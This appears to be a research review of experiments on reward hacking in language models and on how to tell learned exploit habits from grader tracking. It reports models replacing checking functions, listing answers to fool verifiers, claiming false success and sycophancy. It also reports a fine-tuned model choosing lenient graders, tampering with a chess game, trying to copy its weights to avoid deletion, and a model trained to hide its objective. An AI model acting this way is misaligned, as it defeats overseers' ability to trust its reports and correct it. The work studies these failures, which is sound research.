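Accuracy can also rise under rewards that are unrelated to the answers. Gupta and Joshi report that when Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with purely random rewards, its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. A random reward gives every answer an expected advantage of zero, so the gain couldn't have come from information in the reward.

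One explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained the same model on newly generated arithmetic problems, and performance improved steadily only with correct rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs that training with spurious rewards brings out memorized answers in Qwen models, but found no such effect in LLaMA or OLMo. Shao and colleagues themselves point to the training algorithm, GRPO. It *clips* its updates, which limits how far one step can change the probability of an answer, and they argue that this amplifies a tendency toward code-style reasoning that Qwen already had. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a signal, that models outside the Qwen family gain too, and that model strength explains the gains better. Gupta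 and Joshi consider the question open.

A change in accuracy is poor evidence of what a policy learned from its errors, so it does little to help choose among the four policies. A model can improve under a useless grader because training brings out an ability it already had.

### Which feature the update strengthens

An update strengthens whatever in the model made the rewarded answer more likely, which may include more than the part that earned the reward. Egashira and colleagues show this with two runs. The grader passed any answer containing "Certainly" in one run and any answer containing "python" in the other. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% under a sound grader.

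The model put "Certainly" in front of reasoning that was mostly correct, but with "python" it wrote code it couldn't run and then made up the output. Adding "python" to the end of its old reasoning would have earned the same reward, but in its pretraining the word came with a whole way of answering.

To predict such outcomes, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a pattern *t*:

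*C*(*t*) = average of *A**(*y*) over the outputs *y* that contain *t*,

where *A** is the advantage that a perfect grader would assign. If *C* is positive, outputs with the pattern tend to be better than others at the real task. They repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases, chosen from those that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. Common phrases with a negative *C* led to collapse, and common ones with a positive *C* usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative *C* faded away, even though any answer that contained them would have passed.

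In those last runs, the policy did not use the phrase that would have guaranteed a reward. The advantage formula may explain why. Correct answers were more common to begin with and spread faster, and once nearly all attempts in a group pass, a phrase that guarantees a pass gives hardly any advantage. This is a problem for the premise that training strengthens whatever earns more reward, because which behavior spreads also depends on what the model was already doing and what else earns reward at the time.

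Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, directly tested which of two features a model learns to use. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue film reviews. In one version, each prompt began with a rating out of ten, and the reward favored a positive continuation if the rating was above six and a negative one otherwise. The rating was the *target* feature. The *spurious* feature was the word "review", which appeared after the rating in the prompts with high ratings.

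A feature is *extractable* if it is easy to detect in the model's representations. Cruz and colleagues measured this with description length, by training a small classifier to detect the feature and counting the bits needed to send the classifier and the labels. When the target and spurious features always occurred together in training, models tended to rely on whichever was easier to extract. They then added prompts that had the spurious feature without the target. The easiest target features needed no such counterexamples. For harder ones, the model stopped following the spurious feature only when counterexamples made up 1%, 5% or 50% of the training prompts.

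In the 10,000 coding tasks, the tests reject the last day whenever the task concerns a date range, and only then. The model can see the topic in the prompt, but the tests are in a hidden file. If the result for GPT-2 carries over, the model should rely on the topic and learn the error rule. This could change if the prompt described the tests, or if earlier training had made the model likely to think about graders. Date-range tasks with correct tests would be evidence against the rule, but they would be equally strong evidence against the prediction that all such tests reject the last day.

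These results warrant caution because GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and has no representation of its own training. Cruz and colleagues also tested only one pair of features at a time and left out runs in which training hadn't produced a good policy on ordinary prompts.

### Reuse across many tasks

A feature that is hard to learn on one task might still win if it pays off on many. *Physics of RL*, a post on when reward-seeking should emerge, turns this idea into a toy model. It sorts every attempt into one of two kinds, with or without reasoning about how to get reward. On a given *environment*, meaning a kind of task together with its grader, let *q* be the probability of reward-seeking reasoning (the *propensity*), *S* the average reward with it and *L* the average reward without it. The post calls *L* the *local skill*, because it consists of habits that work in one environment and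 may not carry over. The overall average reward is

*R* = *q*·*S* + (1 − *q*)·*L*,

and *S* − *L* is the *skill gap*.

Training changes all three quantities. In a simple version that follows the post's description, a sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, produces *q*, *S* and *L* from underlying numbers *z*, *x* and *y*. Training then moves each of these numbers in the direction that raises *R*:

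d*z*/d*t* = *q*(1 − *q*)(*S* − *L*)

d*x*/d*t* = *a*·*q*·*S*(1 − *S*)

d*y*/d*t* = *b*·(1 − *q*)·*L*(1 − *L*)

The constants *a* and *b*, called *learnabilities*, set how fast each skill improves. In the first equation, reward-seeking spreads only if it earns more than the alternative, and it spreads slowly while it is rare. In the other two, a skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. If reward-seeking starts rare, the local skill gets nearly all the practice and may close the gap before reward-seeking becomes common.

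*Transfer* changes the outcome because an update in one environment also moves the corresponding numbers in others. If there are *N* identical environments and a fraction *c* of each update carries over to every other environment, *z* moves 1 + *c*(*N* − 1) times as fast as it would in one environment alone.

Suppose *S* starts at 0.8, *L* starts at 0.4, *b* is 1, the propensity for reward-seeking transfers fully and local skills don't transfer at all. If *S* stays fixed, reward-seeking becomes dominant at roughly 70 environments when its starting propensity is 1%, 700 when it is 0.1% and 7,000 when it is 0.01%. These numbers would be lower if *S* improved during training. The post likewise plots the required number of environments against the starting propensity on logarithmic axes and finds a nearly straight line. It therefore hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking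 more likely. The post's simulations with varied environments showed the same trend, assuming that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers no worse than local skills.

Cotra imagines a model, Alex, that trains on a wide variety of tasks, and expects this variety to favor broadly applicable understanding over shallow patterns that work only in narrow situations. Redwood Research similarly suggests that training might favor a single goal that applies in every context, because widely applicable patterns get reinforced in more circumstances. It classes hardcoding answers to erroneous tests separately, as a rote habit.

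This argument has a condition: GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so it reinforces a way of thinking only where attempts that use it score higher than attempts that don't. If a model thinks about the tests in four of eight attempts at a sound task, and all eight pass, GRPO gives the thought no credit, no matter how many such tasks there are. The factor *S* − *L* in the equations expresses the same condition. On the 10,000 tasks, a model that can already solve everything has a gap of at most two percentage points, compared with 40 points in the example above. Thinking about tests could also help on sound tasks, as it does for a programmer who checks unusual inputs before submitting. The gap would then be larger for reasons unrelated to grader errors.

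One commenter on the post wanted the model to include the resources each skill requires. If reward-seeking relies on the local skill in every environment, a network gains little from having both and might do better to keep improving the local skill. But the commenter also recognized that one general skill may require fewer resources than hundreds of local ones. Another commenter liked the concept of learnability but thought it quite plausible that context-specific drives lead to faster learning, since they make the effective strategies in each context more salient. The post's author accepts that several assumptions are unrealistic, including that attempts divide strictly into two kinds and that the two skills are unrelated. If local skills also improved the reward-seeking attempts, reward-seeking would prevail more easily.

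One commenter pointed out that general usefulness isn't unique to reward-seeking, since arithmetic also carries over to many tasks. Doing what the user asked carries over too, and the argument from diversity doesn't account for this, which seems to me its most serious gap. "Read the request and satisfy it" applies to all 10,000 tasks and earns the reward on 9,800 of them. Yet the toy model counts it among the local skills, whose transfer the worked example sets to zero. If it transfers as well as reward-seeking does, extra environments speed up the learning of both equally, so *N* drops out of the comparison.

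Separate error rules don't transfer in this way, so task diversity still favors grader tracking when new tasks keep introducing new kinds of error that a model can predict. But if a developer adds a thousand new kinds of task with sound tests, the model mostly gets more practice at doing what people ask.

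## Experiments that planted errors or loopholes in the reward

The noisy-reward studies mostly measured accuracy. Researchers get better evidence of what a policy has learned by training it on a reward with a known flaw, then exposing it to a different flaw. The planted flaw can be an error, meaning a wrong verdict on a certain kind of answer, or a loophole, meaning a way to pass the check without doing the task.

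Experimenters also need a reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones. *Countdown-Code* (2026) uses an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The puzzle is in one file and the test is in another. A separate calculation checks the arithmetic exactly, so an attempt counts as cheating when the test passes but the arithmetic is wrong.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) plants errors in graders of short factual answers, for example by copying the verdicts of a language-model judge and editing some of them. The experimenters therefore know exactly where the edited grader differs from the original. The reward is 1 if the grader accepts the model's answer, 0 if the grader rejects it, and 0.5 if the model says "I don't know". With a perfect grader, answering gives a higher average reward than "I don't know" only when the model is right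 more than half the time. If the grader wrongly accepts some kind of answer, giving that kind of answer can yield the higher reward even when it is usually wrong. A model that has learned the error should therefore stop saying "I don't know" on new questions that call for that kind of answer.

### Loopholes that models find by themselves

A model can learn a loophole without being told that it exists. In one open-source environment, researchers gave Qwen3-4B programming problems and named the function that would check its code, but didn't mention that the model's own code could replace that function. Before training, Qwen tried to replace the function in 0.09% of its attempts. With 256 attempts per training step, that is about one try every four steps, or 18 in the first 80 steps if the rate stays the same.

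GRPO reinforced the exploit, and in all the runs without countermeasures the models learned it within about 80 to 100 steps. On new problems, the trained models passed with wrong code about 79% of the time. In another 14% of cases, the code was correct but the models replaced the check anyway.

The researchers renamed the checking function for these evaluations, so the models hadn't just memorized a name or stored a list of problems. But the loophole was still the one from training, and none of the reported tests covered a different kind. The result therefore fits a grader-tracking policy and an error-rule policy whose rule is "replace the function that does the checking" equally well. The 14% is slight evidence that tampering was a habit, since a correct program would have passed without it. But a model that was unsure of its code might also have tampered to make sure it passed.

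EleutherAI, a research organization, had much more trouble getting models to learn exploits in *Investigating reward hacking*. It built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own flawed checker, and a secure checker tests whether the code really works. The problem descriptions contain hints, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, from which a model could in principle work out the flaw. Under reinforcement learning, Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit the checkers very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits.

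In an example run, the gap between the flawed and secure checkers' rewards grew about one-fifth as fast as the reward itself. Part of the gap came from honest coding attempts with bugs that incomplete tests missed.

The two experiments used different models, prompts and training settings, so comparing them directly is risky. One likely reason their results differed is that every problem in the first environment had the same loophole, so a model that found it by chance a few times could learn a habit that earned reward on every problem. EleutherAI divided its problems among 26 kinds of flaw, so a habit learned on one kind would often earn nothing on the next. If varied errors favor grader tracking, these problems, with hints about each flaw, should have been close to ideal for producing it. Yet little exploitation of any sort appeared in EleutherAI's limited training. This result fits the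 toy model described earlier, in which reward-seeking spreads slowly while it is rare. It doesn't refute the argument that varied errors favor grader tracking, because the models were fairly small and longer training might have changed the result.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to predict which exploit a model will adopt. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO in 36 main runs, using language-model judges as the only source of reward. They tested the hypothesis that exploitation begins after a roughly fixed number of rewarded responses. If so, the model should start exploiting a pattern about ten times sooner when that pattern earns reward ten times as often.

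In four runs, the researchers blocked one exploit, as a developer would by patching the judge. Predictions recorded before training correctly identified the exploit that won in three of the four. The judge's false-positive rate alone predicted none of them. If researchers can predict before training which exploit a model will move to when the first stops working, the switch could come from reinforcement of whatever the model already tends to write, rather than from the model studying its judge for weaknesses.

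Flaws that nobody planted can have even less effect on behavior. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the rate of false positives didn't grow during training, perhaps partly because untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs. The paper's audit confirmed that about 48% of the rewarded false positives in the main model family were real bugs. The rest included cases where the stricter tests were wrong. Because flawed tests can reward mistakes a model already makes, a high rate of rewarded errors after training is not by itself evidence that the model learned to exploit the tests. An experimenter has to compare that rate with the untrained model's rate on the same tasks.

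### Listing the cases instead of finding the rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, describe an exploit that looks at first like a set of stored exceptions. They gave models descriptions of trains labeled eastbound or westbound and asked for a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". A flawed checker tests only whether the answer gives the right label to each train in the prompt, so a model can pass without finding any rule by listing the eastbound trains by name.

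To detect this, the researchers check each answer a second time after renaming all the trains and cars. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names doesn't. They call an answer a *shortcut* if it passes the first check and fails the second.

Each model attempted 1,000 tasks. GPT-5 nano produced 368 shortcuts, GPT-5 mini produced 83 at its highest reasoning setting, OLMo-3.1 32B produced 13, and GPT-5 produced 4. On the 250 hardest tasks, GPT-5 nano found a valid rule 3% of the time and used a shortcut on 184 tasks (74%), so the flawed checker would have given it a score of about 77%.

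Helff and colleagues attribute the behavior to reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, because the eight models they classify as trained without it produced no shortcuts. The comparison is suggestive, but two OLMo-3 models that did have this training produced none either, and the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Their controlled experiment, which trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, is better evidence. One copy was trained with the flawed checker and the other with the renaming check. In the first copy, the rewards under the two checks began to diverge around step 250, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. In the second, the gap stayed near zero. The model received no description of the flaw, so it could learn about it only from its rewards.

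These results fit an error-rule policy or a grader-tracking policy, even though each answer looks like a list of exceptions. The model copies the labels from the prompt, so training has to store only a short procedure, "list the eastbound trains", which works on trains the model has never seen. A task-plus-exceptions policy would have stored the answers to particular training tasks in its weights and would have nothing to list on a new task.

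GPT-5 mini produced more shortcuts at higher reasoning settings, with none at the lowest, 32 at the medium and 83 at the highest. This effect is harder to interpret. Listing may not be a simple reflex, since none occurred at the lowest setting. The model may work out during its longer reasoning that a list would pass. But most shortcuts occurred on hard tasks, so it may also just fall back on a list after failing to find a rule. Helff and colleagues say their test can't show whether the model explicitly represents the strategy.

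GPT-5 sometimes wrote its list as a rule that named particular cars. Helff and colleagues see this as a sign of pressure to conceal the exploit. A simpler explanation is that the model was trying to match the format of the rule the prompt asked for. Telling the model that the checker renames the trains would help distinguish habit from grader tracking, as in the trial with a newly described grader.

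### When one exploit leads to another

A stronger test is to change the flaw between training and testing. After disappointing results with reinforcement learning, EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new ones. When the prompt didn't ask, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

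Stored exceptions can't explain success on kinds of exploit that were absent from training. A separate rule for each of the 13 training exploits can't explain it either, unless some of the test exploits resemble the training ones. Qwen seems to have learned, or already had, a skill that it used mainly when asked. GPT-OSS seems to have acquired a *general exploit habit*, a tendency to look for an easy way past whatever check is in place.

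Such a habit is broader than the error-rule policy in the date-range example, but it doesn't require the model to choose its answers by predicting what the grader will reward. Testing the model with a credible warning in the prompt that the grader rejects all shortcuts would distinguish the two. Given EleutherAI's hints, GPT-OSS may have been reasoning about the checker, but we can't tell from its success rate alone. EleutherAI also found that fine-tuning mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked, so some of the apparent transfer may be greater use of a skill they already had.

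IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes transfer after reinforcement learning, using four "vulnerability games":

- Harmful and harmless requests came in different writing styles, and models learned to rely on the style rather than on whether the request was safe.
- Models reported whether their own answers were correct. When audits were infrequent, they learned to claim success regardless of the truth.
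- The reward for a summary depended on overlapping words, and models produced summaries with high overlap but less value to a reader.
- A flaw in the scoring system let models change their recorded score instead of solving a coding task.

The researchers did not instruct the models to cheat. Models that had learned one exploit generally did better at others or discovered them faster, and fine-tuning a student model on a cheating teacher's outputs made the student cheat more. The article reports the direction of these effects but no rates, so it's unclear how much of the behavior transferred. At least two of the games can be exploited with a simple rule, either relying on the writing style or always claiming to be correct. Faster discovery of a second exploit suggests something broader than such a rule, such as a greater willingness to try unusual answers.

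*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a similar effect in a model trained on one kind of exploit and tested for others. After training on code gaming, the model's rate of *sycophancy*, or telling people what they want to hear, rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in training rewarded it. After training on sycophancy, its rate of code gaming rose from 4.2% to 28.3%.

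A narrow rule about code tests wouldn't make a model more sycophantic, so this result counts against an error-rule policy with one rule per flaw. It's less clear that the model was tracking a grader. Training might have weakened a general tendency toward honest work, which would raise both rates even if the model had no beliefs about what earned reward.

### Demonstrations that describe the grader

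*School of Reward Hacks*, by Taylor, Chua and colleagues, uses a data set of 1,073 short dialogues covering 35 kinds of harmless task, such as writing a poem, an email or a simple function. In each dialogue, the user requests something and describes how they will score it, for example by checking for polite phrases. The assistant then gives a poor answer that scores well on that measure. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning on these dialogues, so the models learned from demonstrations and received no rewards.

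The researchers tested the fine-tuned models on new tasks with exploitable scoring, and on tasks that let the model change how it was scored. When the models could choose who graded their work, they tended to prefer graders likely to overlook poor answers. When they wrote their own reward functions, they tended to make them give the highest value. The fine-tuned models scored above both comparison groups on all but two of the evaluations. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 also played chess in a setting where it could tamper with the game, and it tried to do so 94% of the time.

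The choice of a lenient grader is the result closest to grader tracking, because the model has to predict which grader will give it a better score. A rule such as "include the phrases the user mentioned" wouldn't help it choose. But the training data taught grader tracking fairly directly, since every demonstration described a grader and an answer that exploited it. The simple rule "read how the answer will be scored and aim for that" fits all of them. The study shows that models can generalize this rule widely when humans supply examples of it, but not that mistaken rewards would teach a model the rule in the first place.

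Some of the side effects are also hard to explain as grader tracking. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 sometimes said that AIs should rule over humans, and it was more likely than before to try to copy its weights when told that it would be deleted. Neither behavior earned a better score in those tests. The model may have learned to act like a character that cuts corners and misbehaves, including by exploiting graders. Training only on the coding tasks did not cause this wider misbehavior. Taylor and colleagues take this as some evidence that reinforcement learning on coding tasks may not cause it either, though they note that their tasks were easier than those that models exploit in real training.

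### A model that knows its grader's errors

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set out to build a model that does whatever it believes reward models rate highly, so that other teams could practice uncovering its objective. They invented 52 biases of reward models. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong, and lower scores to advice to see a doctor.

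The researchers first continued the pretraining of Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents, including paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs, that presented the biases as real findings. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, first by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning. They removed demonstrations in which any of the other five biases could have applied. The simulated reward model used in reinforcement learning rewarded the 47 biases, and the other five did not affect its scores.

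The first test used ordinary chat questions and measured

exploitation rate = (responses that apply the bias) / (responses where the bias could apply).

Every recipe, for example, counts in the denominator, but only those with chocolate count in the numerator. The rate for the five held-out biases rose substantially during exploit training, though nothing in that stage rewarded them. The researchers got similar results with two other ways of choosing the five.

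The documents were essential to this result, as a comparison of the versions shows.

| | Without exploit training | With exploit training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the documents | The original model's low rate | Much less spread to biases outside training |
| With the documents | About the same as the original model | Substantial spread to the held-out biases |

Knowing about the biases did not make the model exploit them, and learning to exploit 47 of them did not by itself lead it to exploit the others much. The model exploited the held-out biases substantially only when it had both the knowledge and the training. This matches the condition on the argument from grader errors, that a policy can benefit from an error only if it can predict it. One held-out bias favored poems that end with a comment on the poem itself. Nobody could infer that from a bias toward chocolate in recipes, so the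 model had to learn it from the documents.

There is an alternative explanation of the first test. All 52 biases came from the same collection of documents, which attributed them to a fictional study at Oxford. Exploit training might have taught the model to do the odd things on that list, without any idea of pleasing a reward model. A second test makes this less likely. The researchers put several news articles in the prompt, one of which described a new bias that was on no earlier list, such as a fondness for blocks of code. They then asked about an unrelated article. To rule out general suggestibility, they compared the result with articles that attributed biases to other entities, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. The score was

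(rate of applying biases attributed to reward models) − (rate of applying biases attributed to others).

The tendency to respond more to newly announced preferences of reward models than to those of mathematicians was near zero in the original model and in the version trained only on the documents, and it rose during exploit training. A fixed set of habits, however large, would not explain this difference, so it is good evidence that the model was tracking what it believed about a grader.

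Both tests measure whether the model adds a behavior when it learns that reward models score that behavior highly, but not whether it drops a trained behavior when it learns that they no longer do. The model might have acquired 47 habits along with a general tendency to seek high scores from reward models, and might keep adding chocolate to recipes after reward models stopped rewarding this.

The researchers also made the model hide its objective, which it had sometimes admitted when asked to explain its behavior. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the finished model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data succeeded by finding the documents about reward models. The fourth could only send it prompts, and it failed after more than 70 researcher-hours. According to Marks and colleagues, that team couldn't rule out that the developers had trained the model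 to do each strange thing it did. The team couldn't distinguish an error-rule policy from a grader-tracking policy from behavior alone, at least without knowing which behaviors training had rewarded.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (December 2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B. They used the same synthetic documents but replaced the supervised and reinforcement learning stages with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer the better-scoring one. They held out five biases and removed any training data where these could apply. For the evaluation, they wrote 100 suitable prompts for each of five trained biases and the five held-out ones. DPO made the model exploit both the trained and the held-out biases more.

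Supervised fine-tuning on high-scoring answers alone did not generalize to the held-out biases in this replication. One possible reason, which the study didn't test, is that a pair of answers shows what the grader prefers, while a single good answer doesn't show which of its features mattered. The difference matters for interpreting the other experiments because two methods that teach a model the same exploits from the same background knowledge can produce policies that generalize differently.

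Sheshadri and colleagues also found an internal feature that was active both when the model applied several different biases and when it read the synthetic documents about reward models. We would expect a shared feature if one mechanism caused many of the behaviors. But the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical material, so it isn't specific to the grader, and the researchers didn't report switching it off to see whether the exploits stopped.

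### Exploits without mistaken rewards

*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* reports that exploitation increased even without grader errors. GPT-4o-mini received coding problems with several visible tests, at least one of which was wrong. The model could pass a wrong test only by writing special-case code that didn't follow the instruction. A system prompt told it to pass the tests even if that required a special case, and it wrote such code in 28% of its answers.

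The experimenters then sampled ten answers per problem and kept only the honest ones. They used a language-model judge to filter out answers with special cases, then checked the data by hand and caught two or three that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples. They fine-tuned the model on these examples without the system prompt that had encouraged cheating, and it cheated significantly more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before fine-tuning. When they left the system prompt in the training data, cheating fell.

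The reasoning that came before the honest answers likely explains this. The model mentioned test cases in half of the traces, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In one trace, it considered adding a workaround for the incorrect tests but decided to write the correct logic first. Fine-tuning rewarded none of the cheating, but it taught the model to think about tests under a prompt that hadn't asked it to, and such thoughts could later lead it to write a special case.

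GPT-4o-mini's answers may instead have carried a hidden trace of the original prompt that only the same model would pick up. To test this, the experimenters trained other OpenAI models on the same data. Cheating increased in GPT-4o but decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a great deal from the start. In every model, training without the original system prompt led to more cheating than training with it, so a hidden trace specific to GPT-4o-mini can't be the whole explanation. One commenter expected the increase mostly to disappear if the data contained only the final answers, and the experimenters agreed that this would be a useful test.

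Turner, who advised the project, sees the result as support for his view that training strengthens the computations that led to an answer, and not just the answer. A commenter objected that this confuses written reasoning with hidden computation. Training on written reasoning clearly makes similar written reasoning more likely, but training makes whatever change makes the text easiest to produce, and that change need not strengthen the hidden computation that originally produced it. The objection seems right to me. The experiment shows that the reasoning in the training data matters, but it leaves the more general claim about hidden computations largely untested.

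The results for the four policies weaken an assumption behind the argument from grader errors, namely that a policy must receive mistaken rewards before it starts to track the grader. These models received no wrong answers to store as exceptions or turn into a rule. A developer who repaired every faulty test could therefore still end up with a model that thinks about tests and sometimes exploits them. The experimenters say this mechanism is almost certainly not why current frontier models exploit their graders, and they tested it only on this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. They also trained the models by supervised fine-tuning under a changed prompt, which ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't involve.

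### What transfer can and can't establish

The experiments differ most in where the model got its information about the flaw, and this affects what its later behavior can show.

| Study | How the model learned of the flaw | Training | Held-out test | Policies that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helff and colleagues | From rewards | Reinforcement learning | Same flaw on new tasks | Error-rule or grader-tracking |
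| IBM Research | From rewards | Reinforcement learning | Other flaws | Error rules within a game; a broader habit across games |
| EleutherAI | From demonstrations and hints in the prompt | Supervised fine-tuning | 13 new kinds of exploit | General exploit habit or grader-tracking |
| Taylor and colleagues | From a scoring method in the prompt | Supervised fine-tuning | New scoring methods and a choice of grader | Grader-tracking, or a habit of cutting corners |
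| Marks and colleagues | From synthetic documents | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Five held-out biases, and new ones in the prompt | Grader-tracking, perhaps with trained habits |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | From the same documents | DPO | Five held-out biases | Grader-tracking, or a habit of following the documents |
| *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* | From tests in the prompt | Supervised fine-tuning on honest answers | New problems of the same kind | Error-rule, general exploit habit or grader-tracking |

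Memorizing individual cases doesn't explain any of these results well, because the models exploited flaws on tasks they had never seen. But the planted flaws were mostly regular, so the results don't show what models do with scattered errors that follow no pattern. The networks trained on random wrong labels did memorize exceptions.

Transfer to a new kind of flaw also counts against a narrow error rule, but not decisively, because one rule may exploit flaws that an experimenter considers different. A rule such as "change the thing that does the checking" could cover several of EleutherAI's exploits. A general habit of exploiting flaws could cover even more, and it would produce high transfer rates without the model predicting what a particular grader rewards.

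The best evidence for grader tracking comes from Marks and colleagues, who gave their model more help than the other researchers did. They supplied detailed knowledge of the grader and then rewarded the model for using it on 47 biases. Habits are enough to explain what models did when they had only their rewards to learn from, as in the experiments by Helff and colleagues and IBM Research. But habits may not be the right explanation, since those experiments didn't vary what the models believed about their graders. Højmark and colleagues do vary those beliefs, which makes it possible to test whether a model's behavior follows them.

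## Testing whether behavior follows beliefs about the grader

Changing what a model believes about its grader should change its behavior if it tracks the grader, but not if it relies on stored exceptions and habits. An experimenter who can change that belief, and little else about the model, can therefore test for grader tracking without knowing which errors the model saw in training.

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research developed *Contrastive Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Contrastive SDF) to test whether a model's behavior follows its beliefs about the grader. They applied it to four *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved at different points in training, from an OpenAI o3 capabilities run with no safety training. The later checkpoints sided with the grader more. This is good evidence that grader tracking can grow during reinforcement learning, but it is much less informative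 about whether grader errors are the cause.

### Why the belief can't simply go in the prompt

The easiest way to change a model's belief is to state the new one in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues added a note saying that the grader preferred one coding style and another party preferred the opposite. The o3 checkpoints shifted toward the grader's style, but the late checkpoint shifted no more than the early one, and in many comparisons it shifted less.

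The researchers think that an open conflict between two parties makes a model suspect it is being tested. In one hand-picked transcript, the model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that. A reward-seeker can therefore look loyal to users. The late checkpoint was also less responsive to instructions in general, which would make its behavior shift less whatever its motives.

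Reading the model's reasoning isn't enough either. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least some cases, the model acted on the grader's preferences without mentioning them.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Contrastive SDF puts the belief into the model's weights instead, using the kind of synthetic documents with which Marks and colleagues taught their model about reward-model biases. The procedure has five steps:

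1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to Python code that builds lists with *comprehensions*, a compact one-line form, than to code that uses loops.
2. A language model expands this description into about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers.
3. The researchers produce a matching set in which an opposing authority prefers loops. This authority is the community of people who use coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, or a fictional European Union law that serves as a control.
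4. They fine-tune one copy of the model on both sets, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
5. They give both copies the same coding tasks, with no mention of anyone's preferences, and count how often each writes comprehensions.

The documents describe what each authority wants but not how AI models behave, because a model could otherwise just imitate the behavior it read about. The researchers also repeat the procedure with single versus double quotation marks and with two ways of handling errors. None of these choices affects whether the code is correct.

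Højmark and colleagues added the opposing authority after a simpler design failed. In that design, the documents described only one authority's preference, and they tested models they had trained to please a known authority. Behavior shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote comprehensions. They call this *belief transfer*. It could also make a model that only wants to help users look like a reward-seeker, since the model might assume that users like whatever the grader rewards.

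With two opposed authorities, the measure is

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops) − (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions).

Here is how it would come out for four imaginary models.

| Model | Grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops | Grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions | Grader gap |
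|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 80% | 30% | +50 points |
| Follows users | 30% | 80% | −50 points |
| Writes comprehensions out of habit | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Gives both equal weight | 55% | 55% | 0 |

A shift toward the grader's style can no longer come from a model that is trying to serve users and assumes they share the grader's preference. Familiarity with one style can't produce a gap between the two copies either, since both read about comprehensions and loops equally often. But a gap of zero could mean that the model has a fixed habit, gives the grader and users equal weight, or never recalled the documents while coding. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and they say this would make a null result on a new model hard to interpret.

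For most comparisons they convert each rate *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), before subtracting. The 50-point gap in the first row becomes about 2.2. The conversion matters near 0% and 100%, where rates have little room to change. An 8-point change from 90% to 98% is about 1.7 in log-odds, but one from 46% to 54% is only about 0.3.

### Models with a known target

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they instructed the model to serve the chosen authority, kept the attempts in which it did, rewrote the reasoning to present this as the model's own aim, and fine-tuned the model on the edited attempts.

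On short Python tasks, each version's gaps were in the direction of the authority it had learned to satisfy. For the version that had learned to satisfy the grader, the gap between the grader and users was 81 points on comprehensions. So the method can identify authorities other than the grader.

The results were less clear on three other sets of coding tasks, where the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training. The original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader, and the training did move it toward users on all four sets. Their explanation seems plausible, but it also means that the sign of a single gap isn't a reliable guide to a model's goal. A change in the gap from one version of a model to another is better evidence, because any bias in the documents toward one authority affects both versions.

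### The gap over the o3 run

The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each of the four o3 checkpoints, one for every combination of three coding choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. In ten of these sets, the model writes code in an ethically charged situation, such as one where it could disable a safety monitor, but only its coding style counted toward the gap.

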